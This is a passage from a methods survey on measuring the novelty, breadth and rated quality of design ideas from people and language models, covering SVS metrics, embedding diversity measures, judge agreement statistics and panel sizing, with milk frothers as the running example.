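This can reverse a comparison between people and models. In the mixed pool, the students' ideas average 0.69 for frothing and the model's 0.63, so the students appear more original. But all of the model's ideas use a principle that only one student in 20 thought of. The model scores lower because it repeated itself, which shows a lack of breadth, not of novelty. Using equal numbers of human and model ideas would not solve this. If the model had added 20 ultrasonic frothers instead of ten, ultrasound would score only 0.48, while stirring would rise to 0.70.

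The evaluator can avoid the problem by scoring both sources against a fixed reference set that neither contributed to, such as the frothers already on sale. All the ultrasonic ideas then get the same score, however often the model repeats them, and the repetition shows up when the evaluator measures breadth.

Shah and colleagues also describe a way to score novelty by deciding which solutions are expected before looking at the ideas. For their 46 air-powered devices, they gave a jet 3 points, a turbine 7 and any other propulsion 10. These scores had a correlation of 0.944 with the scores from counting. The two methods would probably agree less if one repetitive source had supplied most of the ideas.

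A reference set can be hard to assemble. Fiorineschi, Frillici and Rotini (2018), in *A-Posteriori Novelty Assessments for Sequential Design Sessions*, could not define a comprehensive set of existing products for their design task, so they counted features within the pool of ideas. Their 35 students worked on the task in three sessions. One idea from the last session scored 8.28 out of 10 for novelty when they compared it only with ideas from that session, and 6.10 when they included the earlier sessions, where its physical principle had been common.

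Counting has other weaknesses, apart from the poor match with experts' novelty ratings in the frother study:

- Rare ideas can be trivial. Sorensen and colleagues cite a study of children's designs in which trivial solutions got high novelty scores. Its authors proposed replacing the score with a plain yes or no.
- Scores bunch together in large pools. Among 932 frothers, a feature that appears once scores 0.999 and a feature that appears ten times scores 0.989.
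- Sketches are often incomplete. All 46 air-powered devices had some form of propulsion, but a sketch of a frother may not show what powers it, and the evaluator needs a rule for scoring the gap.

Researchers have dealt with these problems in different ways. *Uses of the novelty metrics proposed by Shah et al*, a review of papers that cite the method, found that only a few use the original procedure and a fair number use a modified one. "SVS novelty" scores from different papers may therefore not be comparable.

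### The SVS variety score

To measure breadth, Shah and colleagues count the branches at each level of the tree. For one function, the score is:

V = (10*b*₁ + 6*b*₂ + 3*b*₃ + 1*b*₄) / *n*

Here *b*₁ is the number of branches at the level of physical principles, *b*₄ is the number at the level of details, and *n* is the number of ideas. A level with only one branch counts as zero because it shows no variety. When a product has several functions, the researcher takes a weighted sum of their scores.

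In one example, two students each proposed six devices for collecting golf balls from a field. One student's devices all used some kind of shovel and ran on wheels, and the set scored 2.6. The other student's devices collected the balls in quite different ways, and one had no wheels. That set scored 8.7, which matches how most people would judge the sketches.

Because the formula divides by the number of ideas, a team can also raise its score by deleting some of them. Sorensen and colleagues give the example of a set of 11 ideas with 2, 5, 6 and 4 branches at the four levels, which scores 72/11, or about 6.5. Deleting an idea that adds only a detail raises the score to 71/10, or 7.1. This flaw matters for language models because they can easily produce dozens of minor variants. Sorensen and colleagues argue that a new idea should never lower a set's score and that a duplicate should leave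 it unchanged.

Critics have also objected that the weights are arbitrary and that a new physical principle counts several times, because it also adds new branches at the lower levels. *Refined metrics for measuring ideation effectiveness*, by Nelson, Wilson and colleagues, proposed a different measure. According to Ahmed and colleagues, this measure reduces the double counting and changes the weights to 10, 5, 2 and 1, so matching one new branch takes at least two at the level below.

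Ahmed and colleagues tested both scores on sketches of milk frothers. They showed four experts 20 pairs of sets, with six sketches in each set, and asked which set in each pair had more variety. At least three experts agreed on 15 of the pairs. On those 15, SVS and the score from Nelson and colleagues, with its published weights, each matched the experts 5 times, about as often as a random choice among "more", "less" and "equal" would. An index borrowed from economics matched them 9 times.

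That comparison put the tree scores at a disadvantage. The researchers deliberately chose pairs on which the two scores disagreed, and they gave their own index the weights that best fitted the experts' answers. The test also used only ten different sketches. It gives good reason to distrust small differences in SVS variety, but it is weak evidence that the economic index is the right replacement.

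To calculate the index, the researcher squares each kind's share of the pool, adds up the squares and subtracts the total from 1. The result is the chance that two ideas drawn at random, with the first put back before the second draw, are of different kinds. For the 20 student frothers, the index is 0.57. After the model adds its ten ultrasonic ideas, it rises to 0.67, although the pool still contains only four kinds. The index is higher when ideas are spread more evenly across kinds, so repeating a rare idea can raise it.

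### Counting kinds

A simpler measure is the number of different kinds of idea in the set, using a written rule to define a kind. For frothers, the rule might be that two ideas are different kinds if they use different physical or working principles. The result is easy to understand, and duplicates don't change it.

Simply counting the kinds ignores how evenly the ideas are spread among them, so seven whisks, one jar and one nozzle score the same as three of each. The count also rises with the number of ideas, which favors whoever submits more.

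A curve showing the average number of kinds for each number of ideas drawn deals with both. To find each average, the researcher draws that many ideas at random from the set, counts the kinds, and repeats this many times. For the 20 student frothers, five ideas contain 2.5 kinds on average, ten contain 3.2, and all 20 contain four.

Now suppose that a model produces 100 frothers of six kinds, containing 75, 15, 5, 3, 1 and 1 ideas. The full set has two more kinds than the students' set, but 20 of the model's ideas drawn at random contain only about 3.5 kinds on average, so the students' set is slightly broader at equal size. A team willing to sort through 100 ideas would therefore get more kinds from the model, while a team that will read only 20 would do slightly better with the students' ideas.

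The slope of the curve shows whether asking for more ideas is worthwhile. If the last 50 ideas added no new kind, the next 50 probably won't either, unless someone changes the prompt.

### Breadth from embeddings

Sorting thousands of ideas by hand is expensive, so many researchers measure breadth from embeddings instead. They use several measures:

- **Mean pairwise similarity** is the average cosine similarity over all pairs of ideas. A lower value means a broader set. Some papers subtract it from 1 and call the result diversity.
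- **Distance to the centre** is how far the ideas lie, on average, from the average of all the embeddings.
- **Spanning tree length** is the average length of the links in the shortest network that connects all the ideas.
- **Coverage** is how well the set fills a region. One version takes each idea in a reference set and measures the distance to the nearest idea in the set under test.

These measures can disagree. For example, a set of 20 frothers might consist of ten near-identical whisks and ten near-identical nozzles, with ideas of the same kind 0.1 apart and ideas of different kinds 0.9 apart. The average distance over all pairs is 0.52. In a second set, all 20 ideas are 0.5 apart, so the average is 0.50. By this measure the first set is slightly broader, although it contains only two distinct ideas. The spanning tree correctly ranks the second set as broader. Its average link is 0.14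 in the first set, because 18 of the 19 links are short, and 0.50 in the second.

Differences in pool size affect the measures differently. Mean pairwise similarity stays about the same on average when a researcher draws more ideas from the same source. Spanning tree links get shorter as the space fills up, so a large pool looks narrow. The distance to the nearest idea can shrink but not increase as a pool grows, so a large pool seems to cover more. Drawing the same number of ideas at random from each source avoids these effects of pool size.

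An embedding also reflects what a text is about, which may have little to do with how the device works. If a whisk and a steam nozzle are both described as gifts for coffee lovers, their embeddings may be closer together than those of two whisks described for different buyers. Sorting a sample of the ideas into kinds by hand is a useful way to check that the set with the better embedding score contains more kinds.

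### GPT-4 against crowd workers

The largest comparison on engineering problems, *Do Large Language Models Produce Diverse Design Concepts?*, is now dated because it used a 2023 version of GPT-4. Ma, Grandi and colleagues used five design problems, including a milk frother. For each problem, they took 100 solutions that crowd workers had written in 2019, before language models were in wide use, and split them into two sets of 50. They then had GPT-4 generate 16 sets of 50 for each problem with different settings and prompts, for a total of 4,000 solutions across the five problems.

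They measured breadth in four ways, including distance to the centre and the volume of the region each set spans. The measures mostly agreed, and the crowd's sets were broader on average whatever the prompt or setting. For frothers, one GPT-4 set scored 24% below the crowd on a measure of how densely the ideas are packed.

*Exploring the Capabilities of Large Language Models for Generating Diverse Design Solutions*, an earlier version of the paper, gives more detail on what helped. Raising the temperature, which makes a model more likely to pick less likely words, did not steadily increase breadth, and the default settings did best. At the highest settings, the output was incoherent and the researchers left it out. Asking for "creative" or "novel" solutions worked better than asking for "unique" ones, and telling the model it excelled at far-fetched ideas helped considerably.

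The most effective technique was to ask GPT-4 to add more detail and reasoning to each finished solution. That result is hard to interpret because the prompt did not ask for different solutions. Longer texts can differ in more ways, so the embeddings may have moved further apart while the number of working principles stayed the same.

The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell the crowd's solutions from GPT-4's by their embeddings. It recognized 16 of 20 frothers from the crowd but only 5 of 20 exercise devices, and it made no mistakes on GPT-4's solutions. GPT-4's frothers may have been different ideas from the crowd's, or just worded differently.

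### Does the gap appear elsewhere?

Terwiesch and colleagues found a similar gap among ideas for products aimed at college students. Mean pairwise similarity was 0.22 for the students' ideas, 0.41 for GPT-4's ideas when it was given no examples, and 0.43 when it was given examples. Differences in writing style explain little of the gap.

They then calculated the same measure for data from three earlier studies:

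| Task | People | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Problems for a circular-economy business to solve | 0.25 | 0.45 to 0.64 |
| Solutions to such problems | 0.38 | 0.56 to 0.68 |
| Consequences of an imaginary event | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| New uses for an everyday object | 0.17 | 0.19 |

The model's ideas were more alike in all 32 comparisons, whether measured by distance to the centre or by spanning tree length. The gap varied widely and was smallest for GPT-3, the oldest model, on the question about everyday objects. Only the college products were physical products that someone might manufacture, so the evidence for engineering comes mainly from that study and the one by Ma and colleagues.

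### Newer models, pooled vendors and larger pools

In Study 3, Terwiesch and colleagues looked for ways to close the gap. They gave the college-product brief to newer models, took 100 random ideas from each, and reported diversity as 1 minus mean pairwise similarity. They also tried different ways of prompting GPT-4o. The table shows some of the results.

| Source of ideas | Diversity |
|---|---|
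| Students | 0.773 |
| Four vendors' models, pooled | 0.763 |
| GPT-4o with random personas | 0.757 |
| GPT-4 Turbo (April 2024) | 0.756 |
| DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | 0.752 |
| GPT-4o (August 2024) | 0.679 |
| GPT-4 (March 2023) | 0.585 |
| o3-mini (January 2025) | 0.495 |
| GPT-4o, one idea per session | 0.452 |

Most newer models were broader than the original GPT-4. The exception was o3-mini, one of the newest, which was the narrowest of all and kept proposing desk organizers. The researchers write that no single model came close to the students, which seems too harsh because GPT-4 Turbo closed about 90% of the gap between the original GPT-4 and the students. All of these models are now old, so the table can't show whether current ones still fall short.

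Pooling worked because models from different vendors tend to produce different ideas. The pool contained 25 ideas from each of four models, so about three quarters of all pairs combined ideas from two vendors. The published averages imply that the ideas in such pairs were about 0.77 apart, roughly the same as two student ideas. The pooled set did not differ significantly from the students' set. But its lead over GPT-4 Turbo alone was less than 0.01, so pooling mainly protects against happening to pick a model that produces a narrow range of ideas.

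The prompting method mattered as much as the choice of model. Giving GPT-4o a different persona for each batch, such as a nursing student on night shifts, raised diversity from 0.679 to 0.757. Asking it twice to make each idea "bolder" lowered diversity to 0.575, because many of the ideas ended up with similar features, such as scents. Diversity was lowest when each idea came from a fresh session, probably because the model couldn't see its earlier ideas and kept starting from the same likely ones. An evaluator who uses a fresh session for each idea may therefore attribute low diversity to the model when the procedure caused it.

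The researchers also tested whether a larger pool of GPT-4o ideas could make up for the narrowness. For each of the 200 student ideas, they measured the distance to the nearest GPT-4o idea. The average distance fell from 0.546 with 100 GPT-4o ideas to 0.478 with 1,000, and was still falling. For the student idea hardest to match, the distance fell only from 0.762 to 0.711.

So ten times as many ideas brought the model about 12% closer to the students' ideas. Terwiesch and colleagues describe this as approaching human-level coverage, but whether it is depends on how close a second group of students would have come. An evaluator can estimate this by splitting the human ideas in half at random and measuring the distance from each idea in one half to the nearest in the other. If that distance were 0.47, the model's much larger pool would have nearly matched the students' coverage, but if it were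 0.30, the model would still be far behind. This measure also gives no credit for good ideas that are unlike any student's.

### When a broad set is a poor one

A list of random sentences would score very well on most embedding measures. Terwiesch and colleagues found that temperatures above 1 often made the output nonsensical, so any gain in diversity came with a loss of quality. People can inflate breadth too. When asked a question about measuring time, one crowd worker proposed a zip line for a dog. That answer would count as a new kind in any coding scheme and lie far from every other answer.

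Sensible ideas can have the same problem. Purchase intent for a student's idea was about 3 percentage points lower for each additional 0.1 of distance from GPT-4's nearest idea. The students' broader set therefore included ideas far from any of GPT-4's, but buyers, on average, didn't much want them.

For this reason, an engineering team should count only the kinds that include at least one idea with a reasonable chance of working. A team has fewer options if three of twelve kinds of frother could work than if five of six could. The standard should be low at first, because early feasibility scores are uncertain and a strict cutoff might remove the ultrasonic plate along with the unworkable ideas.

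## How far judges agree and how many are needed

Suppose two judges score the same five milk frothers from 1 to 7. Judge A gives them 3, 4, 5, 6 and 7. Judge B is stricter and gives them 1, 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judges rank the frothers in the same order but never give one the same score. A researcher could report any of these figures for their agreement:

| Measure | What it captures | Value |
|---|---|---|
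| Exact agreement | Share of ideas that get identical scores | 0% |
| Cohen's kappa | Exact agreement, corrected for chance | −0.14 |
| Krippendorff's alpha | How much closer the scores for one idea are than scores picked at random | 0.40 |
| Weighted kappa | Like kappa, but a large gap counts more than a small one | 0.50 |
| ICC for one judge | Share of the variation that comes from the ideas, counting strictness as error | 0.56 |
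| ICC for the panel | The same share, for the average of both judges | 0.71 |
| Cronbach's alpha | How consistent the panel average is, ignoring strictness | 1.00 |

Every value in the table is correct, so a study can look much better or worse depending on which one it reports.

### What the measures reward

Exact agreement is easy to understand, but judges who give almost everything a 4 will often agree by accident. Kappa corrects for this by subtracting the agreement expected from chance and dividing by the most that was possible beyond chance:

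kappa = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance)

Correcting for chance agreement, as kappa does, can make a large difference. In *Requirements Framing Affects Design Creativity* (2019), two judges gave the same originality score to 26 of 32 designs (81%) and the same practicality score to 23 (72%). The kappas were closer together, at 0.70 and 0.65. They imply that chance alone would have produced about 38% agreement on originality but only 20% on practicality.

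Plain kappa counts a one-point gap between judges the same as a six-point gap, which is harsh on a seven-point scale. Weighted kappa fixes this, but the researcher has to choose the weights. The 0.50 in the table comes from squaring the gaps, and without squaring it would be 0.14.

Psychologists use Cronbach's alpha mainly to check whether the questions in a test measure the same thing. For a panel, each judge takes the place of a question:

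alpha = *k* / (*k* − 1) × (1 − sum of the judges' variances / variance of the summed scores)

Here *k* is the number of judges. Judge B's two missing points don't affect any of the variances, so alpha is a perfect 1.

Whether strictness should count as error depends on how a team will use the scores. If both judges score every frother and the team keeps the top two, B's strictness lowers all the scores equally and doesn't change which two it keeps. If the judges divide the frothers between them, any frother that goes to B loses two points just because of who judged it. Strictness also matters if the team keeps every idea that scores above 5.

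Real panels show the same spread of values. In *Too Late to Prune* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2026), 148 student teams designed products that combined two everyday objects, such as a refrigerator and a calendar. Two industry experts and two doctoral researchers rated the proposals for creativity. The raters' average scores ranged from 3.05 to 5.36. For single proposals, the ICC was 0.44 for the panel and 0.17 for one rater, and Krippendorff's alpha was 0.03. When the researchers averaged each rater's scores by team, the correlations between pairs of raters ranged from 0.35 to 0.55.

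Huang and colleagues describe this agreement as modest, which is fair. The variances they give imply a Cronbach's alpha of roughly 0.65, a figure that ignores differences in how strict the raters were. Reporting alpha alone would have been defensible, since every rater scored every submission, but it would not have shown that the raters used the scale very differently.

### The Spearman-Brown formula

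A simple formula predicts how much reliability a panel gains over one judge. Let *R*₁ be the ICC for one judge, so that 1 − *R*₁ is the share of error in that judge's scores. Averaging *k* judges divides the error by *k*, so the reliability of the average is:

*R*ₖ = *R*₁ / (*R*₁ + (1 − *R*₁) / *k*) = *k* *R*₁ / (1 + (*k* − 1) *R*₁)

This is the Spearman-Brown formula. It lets an evaluator estimate from a small trial how many judges the full study needs.

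The 98 research ideas that Si and colleagues collected provide a realistic starting value for agreement between judges. *Navigating Ideation Space* (Liu, Shen and colleagues, 2026) compared the novelty scores that different experts gave the same idea on a scale from 1 to 10. Pairs of experts gave the same score 19.6% of the time and came within one point of each other 49.1% of the time. Their scores differed by 1.80 points on average. Krippendorff's alpha was 0.24 when calculated from only the order of the scores and 0.26 when calculated from the distances between them.

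An alpha of 0.26 means that two experts' scores were only slightly closer when they had read the same idea than when they had read different ones. If the scores roughly follow a bell curve, two experts who had read different ideas would have differed by about 2.1 points.

If one judge has a reliability of 0.24, larger panels have these reliabilities:

| Judges | Reliability of their average |
|---|---|
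| 1 | 0.24 |
| 2 | 0.39 |
| 4 | 0.56 |
| 8 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 0.83 |

For eight judges, the calculation is 8 × 0.24 / (1 + 7 × 0.24) = 1.92 / 2.68, or 0.72. Seven judges reach 0.69, so a panel needs eight to pass the usual threshold of 0.70. It would need 13 to reach 0.80 and 29 to reach 0.90.

Most of the 98 ideas had only two or three reviews. *Ground, Iterate, Trace* (Yu, Zou and colleagues, 2026) estimated how reliable the average scores were by randomly splitting each idea's reviews into two halves, correlating the halves, and repeating this 2,000 times. The average correlation for novelty was 0.26, which the Spearman-Brown formula adjusts to 0.42 for the full set of reviews, about what the table would predict. For feasibility, the adjusted figure was only 0.22, with a 95% interval from −0.17 to 0.47, so the averages may contain almost no information about which ideas were more feasible.

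### Planning a panel

*k-Rater Reliability* (2022) argues that a study that uses averaged ratings should report the reliability of the average, because its results depend on that average. This is reasonable as long as the study also reports the number of judges. Otherwise a large panel can hide poor agreement between judges, as it did with the 106 students who rated poems.

*Creativity in temporal social networks* (2019) reports an extreme difference in the ICC for the novelty of ideas, which was 0.945 when 36 participants rated each idea and 0.317 for a different set of ideas with four online raters each. With only four of the participants, the first ICC would have been about 0.66, so panel size explains nearly half of the gap. The rest must come from differences between the raters or between the ideas.

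Panel size can change which group of judges looks more reliable. In *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (2026), a study of text summaries, a panel of five crowd workers had a higher reliability for coherence than a panel of three experts (0.83 and 0.79). But one expert was more reliable than one crowd worker (0.56 and 0.49), and a panel of three crowd workers would have had a reliability of only 0.74.

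The formula also assumes that new judges resemble the existing ones. *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior* (2026) treats the formula's prediction as an upper estimate because its judges were deliberately drawn from different sources. If a team tries out its rating sheet with two appliance engineers and then adds six marketing students, it can't use the formula to predict how reliable the eight will be.

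Small trials also give imprecise estimates of agreement. If two judges rate 30 frothers and their scores correlate at 0.24, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.13 to 0.55. Two judges would be enough to reach a reliability of 0.70 if the true correlation were at the top of that range, but no number of judges would be enough if it were at the bottom.

Planning for a value near the low end is therefore safer. *PainterBench* (2026), a test of drawings made by language models, used the lower confidence bound from its trial to choose 12 raters per drawing. The expected reliability for creativity with 12 raters was 0.85 based on the trial's estimate and 0.76 based on the lower bound.

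A team that only wants to compare the average ratings of ideas from two sources needs fewer judges per idea because, as with the purchase-intent ratings, the errors mostly cancel over many ideas. Suppose the team can collect 200 ratings for each source, and a single judge's ratings have a reliability of 0.24. If eight judges rate each of 25 ideas, the source's average has a standard error of 0.12 standard deviations of a single rating. If each of 200 ideas gets one rating, the standard error falls to 0.07.

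The team should still divide those single ratings among several judges and give each judge ideas from both sources. Otherwise, a judge who dislikes motors would lower the scores of the source with more motorized ideas, and rating more ideas would not correct that bias.

The study by Huang and colleagues shows that a comparison between groups can work with unreliable scores. Some teams could use a language model while they searched for ideas, and others only while they selected and developed them. The first group's submissions scored 0.36 points higher. The four raters often disagreed about which proposals were best, but when the researchers left out each rater in turn, the difference stayed between 0.30 and 0.42.

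### Experts, novices and feature counts on 932 frothers

The most useful study of agreement for engineering ideas is by Miller and colleagues, because they judged the same 932 milk frother ideas by several methods.

The two experts had graduate training in engineering design and at least four years of applied experience. The three novices were psychology students who had rated creativity in at least three earlier projects. Both groups spent about 20 hours in training, where they discussed what the scores meant and practised on sample ideas. They then worked alone for a month and rated every frother from 1 to 7. Separately, two coders used the SVS method to score each frother's novelty and quality.

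In the table below, the figures for one judge and for the highest possible correlation are calculated from the published panel ICCs.

| | Novelty | Quality | Overall creativity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel ICC, two experts | 0.71 | 0.75 | 0.43 |
| Panel ICC, three novices | 0.78 | 0.56 | 0.70 |
| ICC for one expert | 0.55 | 0.60 | 0.27 |
| ICC for one novice | 0.54 | 0.30 | 0.44 |
| Correlation between experts' and novices' averages | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.14 |
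| Highest correlation the noise allows | 0.74 | 0.65 | 0.55 |

One novice was about as reliable as one expert on novelty, but only half as reliable on quality. The novices appear to agree better than the experts on novelty only because there were three of them.

The last row is the square root of the product of the two panels' reliabilities. Because both panels' averages are noisy, this is the highest correlation that can be expected between them, even if both groups are judging the same thing. The correlation between experts and novices on novelty reached this limit. As far as these data can show, the two groups meant the same thing by "novel", although they may have learned this from their shared training.

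On quality, the correlation of 0.50 is below the limit of 0.65, so the groups differed somewhat in what they valued. But a correlation of 0.50 across 932 ideas can't be due to chance, so the paper's summary is too harsh in saying that there was no significant agreement on quality. The practical advice still holds: trained novices can replace experts for judging novelty, but experts or a guided set of questions are better for judging quality.

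For overall creativity, however, the novices agreed well with one another but their scores were almost unrelated to the experts' scores, as with the poems. The experts hardly agreed with each other, and it would take about seven of them to reach 0.70. Miller and colleagues advise against overall ratings of creativity unless someone has validated them first.

The experts' novelty ratings had a correlation of about −0.1 with the SVS novelty scores. Noise can't explain this result, since it would have allowed a correlation of up to 0.78, so more raters would not have made the two methods agree. A later version of the SVS method, which gives new principles more weight than new details, did little better, with a correlation of 0.14.

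The experts' quality ratings correlated somewhat with the coders' quality scores (0.31) and almost as strongly with the coders' novelty scores (0.30). The second correlation is hard to explain if counting rare features measures what experts call novelty.

### Why feasibility is sometimes the harder question

Studies don't consistently find that engineers agree more about whether a device would work than about how original it is, even though the first question has a factual answer.

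For the LiveIdeaBench benchmark (*Evaluating LLMs' Divergent Thinking Capabilities for Scientific Idea Generation with Minimal Context*), Ruan, Wang and colleagues (2024) asked six experts on partial differential equations to rate 22 ideas from language models. The panel's intraclass correlation (ICC) was 0.82 for originality, 0.78 for clarity and 0.45 for feasibility. *Exploration vs. Fixation* (2025), in which five people rated posters made with image generators, found no such gap between criteria.

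| Judges | Novelty: panel ICC | Novelty: one judge | Usefulness or feasibility: panel ICC | Usefulness or feasibility: one judge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two experts, frothers (Miller and colleagues) | 0.71 | 0.55 | 0.75 | 0.60 |
| Six experts, mathematical ideas (Ruan and colleagues) | 0.82 | 0.44 | 0.45 | 0.12 |
| Four raters, product proposals (Huang and colleagues) | 0.44 | 0.16 | 0.26 | 0.08 |
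| Five raters, posters (*Exploration vs. Fixation*) | 0.61 | 0.24 | 0.60 | 0.23 |

Hu and colleagues' trained panel had high ICCs throughout, but agreed better on novelty than on usefulness in five of six tasks.

The words that papers use to describe their agreement don't help in comparing these results. Ruan and colleagues call 0.45 "poor", while *Measuring Combinatorial Creativity in Large Language Models and Humans* (2025) uses a common set of labels in which 0.40 to 0.59 is "fair". Whichever label is used, about 17 such experts would be needed to reach 0.70 for feasibility.

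Ruan and colleagues blame the short descriptions, which were limited to 100 words, and this probably explains much of the disagreement. Many of the ideas propose a neural network that decides where a calculation needs more detail, without saying how the network would learn this. Each expert has to guess the rest, as with GPT-3's bird-cage powder dispenser. Judging originality takes less guesswork because an expert can recognise a familiar proposal from one sentence.

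The milk frother ideas had sketches as well as text, and the experts knew the product, so they could see at a glance that a whisk would work. Miller and colleagues also defined quality broadly, as value, logic, utility and how understandable an idea is, so a judge could give a sensible score without deciding whether a factory could make the device. In the poster study, raters saw the finished posters, and "usefulness" meant how well a poster promoted a certain behaviour.

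An ICC also depends on how much the ideas differ. If the judges' errors and the ideas' feasibility both have a variance of 1, the ICC for one judge is 0.5. If the variance in feasibility is only 0.25, the ICC falls to 0.2, even though the judges are just as accurate. Several of the 22 mathematical ideas were close variants, and two from the same model were nearly identical. A pool of student frothers contains some that would obviously fail, which makes it easier for judges to agree.

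An evaluator can look for the cause of a low ICC for feasibility before paying for more judges. If all the scores lie between 4 and 5, the ideas may be about equally feasible. If the scores range widely and the judges' notes mention missing information, fuller descriptions of the ideas will help more than another judge would. If the judges understood the ideas the same way and still disagree, they may have different standards.

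### Noise and differences of outlook

The Spearman-Brown formula treats all disagreement between judges as error. That is reasonable when a tired judge gives a 3 to an idea they would have given a 5 when rested, and averaging over more judges reduces such errors. But a café owner and a student who disagree about a large, fast steam machine may both be right about their own kitchens, and their average score may be wrong for either of them.

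In *Aggregate vs. Personalized Judges in Business Idea Evaluation*, Hirota, Taniguchi and colleagues (2026) tried to find out how much expert disagreement is of the second kind. They collected 3,109 scores from 27 experts for 307 product ideas that language models generated from patents. The experts had technical or business backgrounds in language processing, computer science or materials chemistry, and all used the same written scoring guide.

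The experts did not apply a common standard, even with the guide. Krippendorff's alpha for technical validity, meaning whether the patented technology could support the product, was −0.03 in language processing and −0.28 in materials chemistry. A negative alpha means that two experts' scores for the same idea differed more than random scores would. Agreement on innovativeness was better, with alphas of 0.33 and 0.46 respectively.

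The experts skipped later questions when an idea was too vague or clearly unworkable, which narrows the range of ideas scored and tends to lower alpha. But this can't explain why they agreed less on technical validity than on innovativeness, since they scored innovativeness only for ideas that had passed an extra check.

Hirota and colleagues report that the experts agreed better on which ideas were above average. They divided the number of ideas that both experts placed in their upper half by the number that at least one of them did. The improvement is smaller than it looks, because two people who each choose half the ideas at random would score about 0.33 on this measure, while random scores give an alpha of 0.

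Their more informative test used language models to predict individual experts' scores. In one version, the model first saw up to nine scores that the same expert had given to other ideas. In another, it saw scores from different experts. The expert's own scores usually gave better predictions, whereas they would have been no more helpful than anyone else's if all disagreement were random.

Part of that advantage could come just from matching the expert's strictness, because a model can learn from nine examples that an expert rarely gives high scores. For example, one expert gave a 2 for innovativeness to software that adapts medical records to each user's role. The model given this expert's scores also gave a 2, while the model given other people's scores gave a 4, even though both models described the idea in much the same way.

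An expert's strictness can't affect which ideas are in their top half, so comparing top halves is a better test of outlook. The personal version matched more of each expert's top half on four of the six questions. The gains were large for technical validity (62% against 46%) and market size (67% against 49%), but tiny for user need. On innovativeness, the version based on other experts did better (68% against 56%). Experts therefore seem to hold stable and different views about technical validity and market size, but the evidence for a personal view of innovativeness is weaker.

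A team can check this for its own panel without a language model by asking each judge to score some of the frothers again a few weeks later, mixed in with new ones so that memory helps less. If two different judges' scores correlate at 0.24 but each judge's first and second scores correlate at 0.70, about 24% of the variation comes from differences among the frothers that all the judges recognise, 46% from each judge's lasting preferences, and 30% from noise.

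Given those figures, the team should find out what the judges disagree about before it hires more of them. If engineers favour one group of frothers and café owners another, the team can report a separate average for each group of judges and decide which customers it wants. If each judge's second scores correlated with the first at only 0.30, nearly all of the disagreement would be noise, and the team should collect more ratings.

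### What noise costs when a team picks a winner

The top-rated idea in a large pool has usually been lucky with its judges as well as good, so its score tends to fall when new judges rate it. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. If the scores follow a bell curve, the best estimate of an idea's true score is:

estimated true score = average + reliability × (observed score − average)

Suppose a panel rates 50 frothers with a reliability of 0.4, which is close to the estimate for the novelty scores in Si and colleagues' data. The highest of 50 scores is typically about 2.25 standard deviations above the average, but the winner's true score is probably only 0.4 × 2.25 = 0.9 standard deviations above the average. If the panel's scores average 4 out of 7 with a standard deviation of 0.8, the winner gets 5.8, but its true score is probably about 4.7.

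The winner is still a better choice than a frother chosen at random. A perfect panel would have picked one about 1.4 standard deviations above the average, so the noisy panel achieves 63% of the possible gain. This share is the square root of the panel's reliability, so each extra judge adds less than the last. If one judge has a reliability of 0.24, a panel of two achieves 62% of the gain and a panel of eight achieves 85%.

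The larger the pool, the more the top score overstates the winning idea's true value. The top score among 500 ideas is typically about 3.0 standard deviations above the average, and with the same reliability of 0.4, the idea's true value is probably about 1.2. If a model supplies 500 frother ideas and students supply 50, the model's best score will beat the students' best by about 0.8 standard deviations even when the two sources are equally good. Only about 0.3 standard deviations of that lead is real, and that part comes from having more ideas to choose from.

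Judging in two rounds often takes fewer ratings than giving every idea a large panel. Eight judges for each of 100 frothers would mean 800 ratings. If two judges instead rated all 100, and ten new judges then rated the best 20, the total would be 400. The team should estimate the winner's quality from the second round alone, because the finalists got through the first partly by luck. But if one judge has a reliability of 0.24, the first two judges have about a one in five chance of eliminating the best frother.

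## Scores computed from text

Even two rounds of judging can take hundreds of ratings, so many teams would like a score that a computer can calculate from an idea's description alone. The simplest novelty scores are calculated without a human or model judge, and are based on how much the idea's text differs from some other text.

### Shared word sequences

One approach compares the sequences of two or three words that the texts contain. For pairs of neighbouring words, the formula is:

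novelty = 1 − (pairs found in both texts / pairs found in either text)

Suppose the comparison text describes an existing product: "a battery powers a small whisk in the milk". It contains eight pairs of adjacent words, from "a battery" to "the milk".

| New description | Shared pairs | Novelty |
|---|---|---|
| "A battery powers a small transducer in the milk" | 6 of 10 | 0.40 |
| "A miniature beater runs on AA cells inside your latte" | 0 of 17 | 1.00 |
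| "Milk the in whisk small a powers battery a" | 0 of 16 | 1.00 |

The first device froths milk by a different principle, since a transducer turns electricity into vibration, but it scores lowest because only one word of the description has changed. The other two descriptions get the highest possible score, although one describes the old whisk in new words and the other is the original sentence backwards.

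Differences in length also distort the score. A 31-word idea copied word for word from a 201-word text shares all 30 of its word pairs with that text, yet it still scores about 1 − 30/200 = 0.85.

This method can capture only novelty of wording. That is enough to catch a model that has copied a retailer's description.

### Embedding distance

Embeddings are less affected by rewording than word matching is, because words with similar meanings, such as "whisk" and "beater", have similar embeddings. The usual novelty score is 1 minus the cosine similarity between the embeddings of the idea and the closest item in the comparison set. This score could indicate whether an idea concerns a subject that earlier products or papers do not.

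Embedding similarity can still miss a decisive change to one component. The whisk and the transducer are both small battery-powered devices that go in milk, so their embeddings will probably be close. One method compared in *StructSim* (2026), a study of similarity between design ideas, may help. GPT-5.5 writes a short description of how each idea solves the problem, and the comparison uses embeddings of both the description and the original text. This gives the mechanism more weight, but any mistake in the description affects the score.

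An idea can also score as distant because of its writing style, as *The Value of Not Knowing* (2026) warns, or because it is irrelevant, like the crowd worker's zip line for a dog.

Similarity scores are hard to interpret without knowing which embedding model produced them. Liu and colleagues tested SPECTER2, a model made for scientific papers, on pairs of papers about different research problems. The average similarity was 0.84. After they retrained the model on citation links, the average for these pairs fell to 0.06, while pairs about related problems averaged 0.79. A similarity of 0.8 would therefore suggest a close match in the retrained model but no particular connection in the original.

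The comparison set matters just as much, as it does for any measure of novelty.

### Perplexity

A language model gives each possible next word a probability. Perplexity summarises how improbable the actual words were:

perplexity = exp(−(1/*N*) × Σ ln *p*ᵢ)

Here *N* is the number of words and *p*ᵢ is the probability of word *i*, given the words before it. (Real models use pieces of words.) The perplexity is 2 if every word has a probability of 0.5, and 10 if every word has a probability of 0.1.

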